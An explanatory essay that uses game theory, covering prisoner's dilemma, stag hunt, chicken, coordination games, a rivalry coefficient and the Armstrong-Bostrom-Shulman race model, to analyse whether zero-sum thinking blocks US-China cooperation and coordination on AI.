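# Competition, Cooperation and Coordination on AI between the United States and China

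## What competition, cooperation and coordination mean

Companies in the United States and China lead the world by a wide margin in building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country a global leader in the field by 2030. The American plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the AI Race*. Both countries also face dangers from AI that neither can prevent alone, including accidents, misuse and an unintended military clash. Commentators therefore argue over whether the rivalry prevents agreements that would benefit both countries, and many blame the belief that AI is a contest with a single winner. Judging that claim requires some definitions, most of them from international relations and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend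 on what others choose).

The two governments compete if both want to lead in making the most advanced chips, since only one can. They cooperate if companies in both countries are about to begin a risky training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model, and the governments agree to delay. Each gives up a possible head start to avoid a danger to both. They coordinate if both already want to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents and they agree on one message format, so that duty officers on either side can read a warning at once. Neither government gives up an advantage by doing this, and each only needs to know which format the other uses.

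In competition, each side seeks something only one can have, or more of something than the other gets. In cooperation, each side gives up a tempting action so that both end up better off. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will do the same. In coordination, each side matches its conduct to the other's because a mismatch hurts both, and once they match, neither gains by changing course alone. Two governments can compete and coordinate at the same time, for example by competing for the lead in chips while using the same format for warnings.

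### How scholars use the words

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) sorted relations between governments into harmony, cooperation and discord. In harmony, the policies each government pursues without regard for the others happen to help the others reach their goals, so nobody has to adjust. Where policies obstruct one another, governments may adjust them to fit. The result is cooperation if the adjustment works and discord if nobody tries. Keohane called this adjustment "policy coordination", so in his usage coordination is a means of achieving cooperation, not an alternative to it. The delayed training run and the shared warning format would both count as cooperation. He also insisted that cooperation is a reaction to actual or feared conflict, so governments in perfect agreement don't need it.

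Stein (1990), in a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* first published as an article in 1982, drew a finer distinction between two situations in which self-interested states do better by deciding jointly. In a "dilemma of common interests", separate choices lead to a result that both sides like less than one they could reach together, and they need "collaboration" to reach the better one. In a "dilemma of common aversions", both sides want to avoid some result but can do so in more than one way, and they need "coordination" to settle on the same way. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected that scholars had come to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination problems differ from it in how much institutional structure they need and in how stable and adaptable the resulting arrangements are. He meant the coordination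 model to supplement the older one.

From here on, "cooperation" has the narrow meaning that Stein gave "collaboration", and "coordination" has the meaning that Stein and Snidal gave it. "Joint action" covers both, which is roughly what Keohane meant by "cooperation".

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) studies situations of mixed motives, in which the parties have both a quarrel and a shared interest. Schelling later recalled a visiting scholar of nuclear strategy and alliance politics who had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side but had supposed them separable. In AI, the two can be part of the same choice. A decision to delay a training run, for example, involves both a danger the two countries share and the loss of a head start. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a think-tank paper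 from Donald Trump's first presidency, proposes that the countries identify where cooperation would benefit both and where their interests conflict. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to handle decisions that involve both.

### Equilibrium and five games

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Two governments that use the same warning format are in equilibrium, because if one switched alone, the other could not read its warnings. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two governments racing at great risk may also be in equilibrium, if either would be even worse off by stopping alone.

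In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. Higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for AI. Fearon (1998) complained in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that theory gives no guidance on how to assign such numbers, so most of the argument is about what the players want. People also disagree about which game AI most resembles.

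In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. For example, two governments might bid for a factory's fixed output of chips, each counting only the chips it receives. If one gets more than half, its gain over an even split equals the other's loss.

| Zero-sum | China bids low | China bids high |
|---|---|---|
| **US bids low** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **US bids high** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

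Both governments bid high. Joint action can't help them here because no outcome is better for both than any other. This changes if they also care about the money they spend. Both would then prefer two low bids to two high ones, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. In the AI version, each government chooses either to hold back for safety or to race.

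| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the other side does, and the same is true for China. Both sides race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Joint action fails because each side is tempted to race even when it knows the other will hold back.

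That certainty would be enough in the stag hunt, a game that comes from Rousseau's story about a group of hunters. If they all keep to their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing.

| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now both countries' first choice and an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, and distrust leads to it. In *Fortune*, Babic and Wong (2026) describe the stag for the United States and China as partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes and partly commercial development that benefits both. If the payoffs measure how much each outcome is worth, and not just how the outcomes rank, restraint is the better bet for the United States only if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to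 show restraint. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 1 to −2, that threshold rises to 80%.

Scholars disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Stein thought that two states aware of each other's preferences would converge on the outcome both like best, and that a treaty would add only reassurance, as extradition treaties do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is more pessimistic. A hunter may fear that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot control his impulses, or doubts a third hunter, and voicing that fear makes desertion more likely. The two views differ over how well the players know one another, and Stein's condition is hard to meet in AI, where much of the work is secret. The stag hunt also has features of both coordination and cooperation as defined above. Once both sides trust each other to show restraint, neither has a reason to abandon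 it, as in coordination, but a side that shows restraint alone gets hurt, as in cooperation.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A similar case would be two uncrewed patrol boats, one American and one Chinese, on converging courses.

| Chicken | China gives way | China holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **US gives way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US holds course** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

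Chicken has two equilibria, and in each, one side gives way. Each government therefore gains by convincing the other that it cannot or will not turn. This brinkmanship is the obstacle, because if both governments succeed, the boats collide. Stein noted two kinds of solution. The two sides can accept a rule about who gives way, which then holds by itself, or they can agree that both will give way, which requires assurances because each is still tempted to hold course.

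In the game called the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Choosing a warning format has the same structure if each government would like the other to adopt its own.

| Battle of the sexes | China uses format A | China uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but disagreement over terms can prevent a match. Schelling tried a game with these payoffs, in dollars, on an informal sample of people who could not talk to each other. Player A won $3 and player B $2 if both wrote "heads", and the prizes were reversed if both wrote "tails". Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's wrote heads. He called such a conspicuous option a focal point, which each party picks because each expects the other to expect it. Most B's accepted the option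 that favoured A, since holding out would have won them nothing. If those answers were paired at random, they would match about 58 per cent of the time, with average winnings of about $1.66 for A and $1.25 for B. Both would have averaged $1.25 had everyone tossed a coin, so almost all the gain went to A.

Other focal points were stronger. In one problem, two people had to divide $100 without speaking, and would get nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, the finder of some lost money and its owner had to agree on a reward. A mediator with no authority suggested a figure, and all 15 respondents accepted it.

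### Why cooperation needs inspection and coordination mostly does not

A promise of restraint does not remove the temptation to race, and may even increase it, because a rival who keeps the promise is easier to overtake. A domestic court would enforce such a bargain, but as Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, there is no international sovereign to do so. States have to rely on threats against each other instead. If the prisoner's dilemma repeats without a known end, each side can restrain itself for as long as the other does and race permanently after a breach. With the payoffs above, a state that breaks the promise gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if all later rounds together count for at least as much as the present one, which happens when each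 round counts at least half as much as the one before.

This reasoning assumes that the victim notices the cheating. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheater gains twice before the punishment begins, and the required weight on future payoffs rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. This is why arms control has elaborate procedures for detecting breaches. Stein argued that an agreement of this type has to define cheating, make it observable and specify how each side will check. He doubted that repetition would often suffice without such an agreement, since states can disappear and the stakes are usually too high to risk being exploited.

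Coordination requires less than cooperation. The parties need to communicate and have some way of choosing among the options. Pilots who fly between countries speak enough English to talk to a control tower, and nobody inspects them for secret defection, because a pilot whom the tower cannot understand endangers himself first. Departures from such a rule are open, and are usually a protest against its terms. Stein used the example of a crossroads to show that the choice of rule can be fair or unfair. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens always favours the same driver, whereas priority for the car on the right favours each in turn.

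A coordination problem can also become a cooperation problem. For decades states divided radio frequencies by registering whichever were free. As the band filled, Stein wrote, some newer states came to prefer a jammed signal to no signal, and the old convention no longer worked for them.

Fearon raised the most damaging objection to this division. He argued that nearly every real agreement poses both problems, because governments must first choose among many possible deals and then enforce the one they sign. The delayed training run fits this description. Before anyone can verify a delay, the two governments have to agree how large a run it covers, how long it lasts and who may inspect what, and each will prefer different terms. The longer both sides expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce but the harder it is to reach, because they have more to lose by cheating and more to gain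 by holding out for better terms at the start. The labels are therefore best applied to the parts of an agreement, and a failure to agree on AI may come from either part.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even if neither wants to be ahead. Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any other country with colonies and trade. When Germany in turn built a fleet, Britain saw it as directed against Britain. A state's good intentions only partly reassure others, because a government cannot bind its successors.

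According to Jervis, cooperation is more likely when mutual restraint brings larger gains, a side that restrains itself alone loses less, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, both sides lose more if both defect, and each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. He gave special weight to the loss from being exploited. A state can wait if it would survive being cheated, but it will act on the first ambiguous sign if it fears ruin. Brookings applied the idea to AI, warning that as the technology enters weapons, each side may bring innovation under state control and limit transparency to gain an advantage.

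Temptation, distrust, brinkmanship, a quarrel over terms and the security dilemma can each prevent joint action between governments that care only about their own results, not about beating each other. A failed negotiation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that zero-sum, single-winner thinking caused the failure.

### The claim in four links

To these ordinary obstacles, the claim adds zero-sum differentiation, which means treating distance from the rival as a gain in itself, whether that distance is a lead, a separate technology or a separate standard, and treating anything shared as a loss. The argument that this keeps the two countries from acting jointly has four steps.

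1. *Each side sees the prize as indivisible.* The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes, as a critic, the belief that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) wins, because the winner will turn it to strategic use. Babic and Wong cite Trump's declaration that America started the AI race and will win it, and the argument of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that export controls on chips are essential to an American victory. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the race idea to a winner-takes-all view of capitalism. Against all this, Bennett School (2026), from the University of Cambridge, holds that Washington measures leadership by computing scale, market value and test scores, and Beijing by how deeply AI enters public services and industry. If so, the two may not be after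 the same prize.

2. *Each side then values the gap.* If only the first to finish gets anything, a step forward by the rival is a loss even when it takes nothing away directly. There are other routes to the same attitude. Keohane pointed out that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may for that reason resist a mutually beneficial deal that helps others more.

3. *Valuing the gap changes what is rational.* Stein gave the extreme case, in which each side maximises the difference between its own result and its rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual restraint then scores 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual racing 2 − 2 = 0, so neither side has any reason to prefer restraint. The warning format fares no better. Under format A China trails by one point, under format B the United States does, and with no common format the gap is zero, so each government insists on its own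 and neither can read the other's warnings. Real governments presumably fall somewhere short of this extreme, and a number called the rivalry coefficient expresses how far.

4. *Shared arrangements decay.* Governments stop making the adjustments that joint action requires, and existing exchanges, standards and institutions shrink or split. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* connects the priority on winning with American hostility to international coordination on matters such as bias and privacy, and with the narrowing of joint safety work to cybersecurity and alignment (keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions). It also reports that the same administration accepted more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers, which is not what a government that counted every shared thing as a loss would do.

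## How caring about the gap changes the game

The damage rivalry does depends on which game the two countries would be playing without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments that are indifferent to each other's fortunes already fail to show restraint, and rivalry only makes restraint harder to achieve. In a stag hunt, such governments can achieve restraint, but rivalry could prevent it. Scholars disagree about which game AI resembles. Simple algebra shows how much rivalry it takes to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

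### Is AI a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong begin with what kind of good AI is. Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. They describe a race as a contest for a good that is rivalrous but not excludable, so the outcome depends on who gets it first. They think AI models are excludable but not rivalrous. Owners can exclude people, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, showed when he decided to shut Chinese users out of the company's GPT models. But one person's use of a model takes nothing from anyone else's, apart from a small amount of energy and data. Babic and Wong hold that goods of this kind give rise to a stag hunt.

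Babic extended the argument on Policy Prompt, a podcast from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In the episode *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt*, he contrasts AI with the space race. The space race had a clear finish and a clear prize, he says, so a country sure of coming second would have done better to save its money. AI has no such finish, and its mathematics is too widely known for anyone to guard it as governments guarded nuclear secrets. He concludes that countries are stuck in the worse of the stag hunt's two equilibria, and that reaching the better one is a political problem rather than a mathematical one.

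The description fits only part of AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases models that anyone can download and run. Babic and Wong cite this to show that models are not rivalrous, but it also means DeepSeek cannot exclude anyone from using them. Chips, unlike models, are rivalrous. The essay opens with Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China for a 25% fee, and a processor in a Chinese data centre is not available to an American one.

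A bigger problem is that the type of good doesn't determine the payoffs. Two intelligence services can exploit the same secret flaw in widely used software at once, and either can keep its knowledge to itself, so the knowledge is excludable but not rivalrous. Each service would still much prefer to be the only one that knows, because the other can use the flaw against it. A method for forecasting floods is equally easy to copy and to withhold, yet a country loses little or nothing if its neighbour has it too. The two cases are different games because they differ in how much one side loses when the other gains.

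Older research on collective action supports the objection. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, argued that people deciding whether to contribute to a public good, one that is neither rivalrous nor excludable, are not necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that important classes of these problems are better represented by assurance games (another name for stag hunts) and especially by chicken. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, similarly argues that a commons such as shared pasture, where one user's gain leaves less for others, can be a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt. If one type of good can produce three games, we cannot tell which game two governments are playing just by classifying AI as a type of good.

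Babic and Wong may still be right about the game, for other reasons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is so dangerous to whoever runs it that it is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as a stag hunt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that either a forced race or a trust problem can result, depending on how much the winner gains and how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. Both works estimate the value of the outcomes before deciding which game applies, which is a sounder procedure.

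### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. They measure a state's security by this formula:

security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

The rivalry coefficient is ψ (psi). If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses alone falls behind, so both states cut safety to the lowest level they can tolerate, which is less than would be best for the world.

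But the formula alone doesn't produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it pauses, and that ψ is 0.5. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But each scores 10 − 5 = 5 if both race and only 6 − 3 = 3 if both pause, so both prefer the race. This is because the formula includes capability but not danger, which Catalini and colleagues consider only when they compare the outcome with what would be best for the world. Racing in this example doesn't depend on rivalry either, since at ψ = 0 it still brings 10 instead of 6. To show how rivalry affects a bargain, one has to apply the formula to payoffs that already include the danger.

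Different decisions about AI may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game, with the battle of the sexes as one form. In its scenario about lethal autonomous weapons, a state's best outcome is to accelerate while its rival accepts strict limits, and its worst is the reverse. The benchmark's designers chose that ranking, so it is not evidence of what governments want. The classification does suggest that a government could face a prisoner's dilemma over weapons and a stag hunt over safety testing in the same year.

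### From a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs below are illustrative, like the earlier ones, and so are the values of ψ and all the thresholds calculated from them. The starting point is the earlier stag hunt, except that a state that restrains itself alone now gets 0 instead of 1.

| Stag hunt before rivalry | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
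| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose each state values an outcome at its own payoff minus ψ times its rival's. At ψ = 0.5, a state would give up as much as half a point of its own payoff to reduce its rival's by one point. Mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4ψ to each state, and mutual racing is worth 2 − 2ψ. Racing alone is still worth 3, because the rival's payoff is zero, and restraining alone is worth −3ψ.

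Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's estimate, that China will restrain itself. If China does, the United States gains (4 − 4ψ) − 3 = 1 − 4ψ by restraining itself too. If China races, the United States loses (2 − 2ψ) + 3ψ = 2 + ψ by restraining itself alone. Restraint is worthwhile if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

*p*(1 − 4ψ) ≥ (1 − *p*)(2 + ψ)

which simplifies to

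*p* ≥ (2 + ψ) / 3(1 − ψ)

where 3(1 − ψ) is the whole denominator. China faces the same calculation.

| ψ | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | No level is enough |
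| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | No level is enough |

Rivalry makes restraint riskier well before it changes the type of game. At ψ = 0.2, mutual restraint is still each side's favourite outcome, but neither should hold back unless it is 92% sure the other will too. At 0.25, it would have to be certain. Above 0.25, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 1, the game is zero-sum and they have nothing left to bargain over. Bruns describes the reverse, in which changes in how people rank the outcomes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game where everyone's interests agree.

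A state that deserts a restraining partner gives up 1 point, getting 3 instead of 4, and its partner loses 4 points. Desertion becomes attractive once 4ψ exceeds 1, so the limit on ψ is 0.25. More generally, the limit equals what the deserter gives up divided by what its partner loses.

This reasoning applies to a case Babic described in a podcast interview. He said that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference based in the United States, had announced that it would refuse papers from institutions on an American restricted list, many of them in China. He couldn't see how this served the United States, which would lose access to good research. A government with ψ = 0 would agree with him, but one with a high enough ψ would accept the loss if China lost more. The conference may have had a different motive, since Babic suspected political pressure. A backlash had also left the policy in doubt when he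 spoke.

Small changes in the payoffs move the limit a long way. If a lone racer gets 3.8 instead of 3, it loses only 0.2 points by deserting, and the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Even without rivalry (ψ = 0), restraint then requires 91% confidence that the other side will also show restraint. If the lone racer still gets 3 but the lone restrainer gets 1, as in the earlier stag hunt, the limit rises to 0.33. If a lone racer gets more than 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma even without rivalry.

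This matters for the claim that single-winner thinking prevents joint action. A government that expects the winner to take nearly everything will see much to gain from racing rather than acting jointly, and may race even if it doesn't care how its rival fares. A government that cares about the gap may race even for a modest prize. The two motives often go together, but they are separate causes, and an observer who sees only the racing can't tell which is responsible.

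If even one government cares enough about the gap, both countries will race. Suppose that ψ is above 0.25 in Washington and 0 in Beijing. The United States will race whatever China does, so China will race too, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself alone. Suspicion can have the same effect. If Beijing sees a 40% chance that ψ is above 0.25 in Washington, it can be at most 60% confident of American restraint, which is less than the 67% it needs to hold back. Two governments with no interest in the gap could therefore race because each misjudges the other.

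The calculation so far assumes that a country's choice doesn't affect its rival's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that refrains from racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. In the extreme case, a rival is certain to race if you race but may hold back if you hold back. The confidence needed for restraint then drops from 67% to 50% at ψ = 0, and from 92% to 58% at ψ = 0.2. It drops only if the rival sees the restraint in time to respond to it.

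### A common standard

Rivalry affects coordination differently. Suppose the two countries must each choose a technical standard for AI. If they adopt a common standard, the country whose standard it is gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they use different standards, both get 0.

China will accept the American standard if 1 − 2ψ is at least 0, that is, if ψ is no more than 0.5. The same rule explains this limit, because if China refused, it would lose 1 point and the United States would lose 2. Above 0.5, China prefers no common standard to an American one, and the United States prefers none to a Chinese one, so each keeps its own and both get nothing. With these payoffs, governments with ψ between 0.25 and 0.5 can still share a standard, even though they would race against each other in a single round.

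That order depends on how evenly a standard divides the benefits. If the country whose standard prevails gets 5 and the other gets 1, agreement fails once ψ passes 0.2, sooner than restraint does. Both countries would accept a neutral standard worth 1.5 to each at any ψ below 1. Rivalrous governments thus have a strong reason to look for terms that favour neither side, even if those terms are technically a little worse. At ψ = 0.75, for example, both countries would accept a neutral standard worth only 1 to each, despite its low total benefit, but neither would accept the other's standard.

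They could also take turns, with an American standard for one generation of the technology and a Chinese one for the next. Above ψ = 0.5, however, a country does worse in its turn by giving way than by refusing, so it agrees only because it expects the other to give way later. At ψ = 0.75 it loses 0.5 now and gains 1.25 next time, so it will agree if it values the next turn at least 40% as much as this one. Rivalry has turned a coordination problem into a cooperation problem, and each country now needs assurance that the other will give way when its turn comes.

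### When the game repeats

Even above ψ = 0.25, restraint is possible if the two countries expect to face the same choice many times and each would answer a breach with permanent racing, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A breach brings 3 instead of 4 − 4ψ in the first round, and 2 − 2ψ instead of 4 − 4ψ in every later one. Let the discount factor be the weight a state gives to each round compared with the one before. Between ψ = 0.25 and ψ = 1, restraint can last if the discount factor is at least

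(4ψ − 1) / (1 + 2ψ)

The minimum patience required is 0.5 at ψ = 0.5 and 0.8 at ψ = 0.75. It approaches 1 as ψ does, so in a nearly zero-sum contest only an almost perfectly patient state would keep its promise. The requirement rises quickly because greater rivalry both increases the immediate gain from cheating and reduces the benefit of continued restraint in each later round. As ψ goes from 0.5 to 0.75, the gain rises from 1 point to 2, while the benefit falls from 1 point to 0.5.

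Taylor called such conditional cooperation "a very precarious business", since it requires each player to know how the others have behaved. This knowledge matters more as ψ grows, because a hidden breach becomes more tempting.

Repetition also brings back the problem of trust. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on an online forum, points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt, because permanent racing and conditional restraint can both be equilibria. The less patient a state is, the more trust it needs to choose restraint. Suppose its rival will either follow the same conditional strategy or always race. At ψ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the state does better by starting with restraint if the rival is at least 24% likely to follow the conditional strategy. At a discount factor of 0.6, the figure is 83%. The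 post adds that repeated games usually have several good equilibria that favour different players, and that players who insist on incompatible ones can end up punishing each other forever.

All this assumes that there will be later rounds. If each round carries some chance that one side wins for good, the future is worth less, and the effective discount factor is the original one multiplied by the chance that the contest continues. For example, two governments with a discount factor of 0.9 and ψ = 0.75 need an effective discount factor of at least 0.8 to sustain restraint. A 10% chance of a final victory in each round lowers it to 0.81, which is just enough. A 15% chance lowers it to about 0.77, which is too low. The real effect may be worse, because this calculation assumes that the two sides' actions don't change the chance of a final victory. If racing makes a state more likely to be the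 winner, the temptation to race is stronger. In either case, restraint depends on whether the governments expect a final victory, and they may be mistaken about that.

### Where the concern comes from

International relations scholars argued about ψ, under other names, long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known argument for taking it seriously is *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco, 1988). Grieco reasoned that no authority protects states from one another, so each has to worry that today's partner will be tomorrow's enemy. A state may therefore turn down a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more. He expressed a state's utility as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's and *k* is its sensitivity to the difference. Apart from a change of scale, this is the same as subtracting ψ times the partner's payoff from the state's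 own, with ψ = *k*/(1 + *k*). The limit of 0.25 above corresponds to a *k* of one third, and a ψ of 0.5 to a *k* of 1. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, and higher on security than on economic matters. By that reasoning, the United States and China should find military AI one of the hardest subjects to agree on.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces the disagreement to the constraints states face, whereas earlier scholars had mostly traced it to what states want. The states in Powell's model want only to do well themselves. If they would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, a rival that gains more now can use its advantage to attack later, so each state must watch the gap to protect itself. If they would lose too much by fighting, the same states can ignore the gap and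 cooperate. On this view, ψ reflects how dangerous the rival's gains are rather than a fixed attitude, so it should be low for software that reads X-rays and high for software that finds submarines.

If Powell is right, a government that values the gap may be responding correctly to a real danger, and telling it to stop thinking in zero-sum terms would be poor advice. Making AI gains harder to turn into an attack, for example through better defences, would be more useful. But the same model may serve a hospital and an army, so a government can't easily treat one use as harmless and the other as a threat.

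*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a scholar's blog post that draws on Powell, raises the further difficulty that when two countries divide a fixed thing, more for one already means less for the other, so asking whether they care about absolute or relative gains adds nothing. It describes a settlement in which China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Parts of the AI contest are like this, such as the supply of the newest chips in a given year, but a method for preventing accidents is not.

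Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers above partly support this finding. In the stag hunt, concern for the gap cannot destroy the restraint equilibrium until ψ passes 0.25, although any such concern makes that equilibrium harder to trust. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where mutual restraint was worth 3 and racing alone 4, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises as soon as ψ exceeds 0, from 0.5 at ψ = 0 to 0.67 at ψ = 0.25 and 0.8 at ψ = 0.5. The disagreement between Babic and Wong and Catalini and colleagues therefore has practical consequences, because a moderate amount of rivalry might be tolerable in the game that Babic and Wong describe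 but ruinous in the one that Catalini and colleagues describe.

Snidal also found that the effect weakens with more than two competitors. Suppose each of three countries subtracts ψ times the average payoff of the other two from its own. A deal gives the first country 1 point, the second 2 and the third nothing. With only two countries, the first would refuse once ψ passed 0.5. With three, it accepts at any ψ up to 1, because it moves ahead of the third country even as it falls behind its partner. But if it fears only its partner, the third country makes no difference. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the argument in a published exchange. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. He considered Powell's model constructive but said it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal defended his result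 with an additional proof.

Whether AI has two players or many depends on the decision at issue. Wong argued on the podcast that it has many, and gave the example of Kenya, which adapts existing models to Swahili and local farming without trying to compete at the frontier. Roussel and colleagues justify a two-player model by pointing to how few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Wong's description fits a technical standard, which needs adopters all over the world, so the United States and China have to consider third countries as well as each other. The two-player model fits a limit on the largest training runs, which would mainly bind those two countries. Snidal agreed that concern for the gap does the most harm when there are only two players.

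## Models of an AI race with a shared danger

The games in the previous section included the danger of AI in their payoffs. A government that got 2 from mutual racing got it for certain, and the tables didn't distinguish losing to a rival from being ruined along with it. Several researchers have built models that treat these outcomes separately. In these models, racing creates a chance of disaster, usually for both sides, and each side weighs that chance against the risk of finishing second. The models give different results on whether a worse disaster makes restraint more likely and whether the two sides are safer when they know more about each other.

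### The first model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

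A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, so the effect on who wins depends on μ. If μ is 10, that rarely changes the winner, but if μ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity resembles the rivalry coefficient ψ, but the game isn't zero-sum even at *e* = 1, because every team gets 0 in a disaster.

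Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it is. In equilibrium each chooses a safety level of 0.5, wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. But as in a prisoner's dilemma, either team could then gain by cutting its safety to 0.9, which would let it win about 60% of the time and raise its expected payoff to about 0.54.

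Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability, because they can't tell whether they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes the most risk when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if the other team is weak too.

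When both teams' capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the stronger team leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2. The other team would prefer that to losing, because it gains nothing if it loses and would have an almost 20% chance of success if it overtook. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, where the other team could overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and half the enmity, the leader's safety level would be 0.6.

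Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

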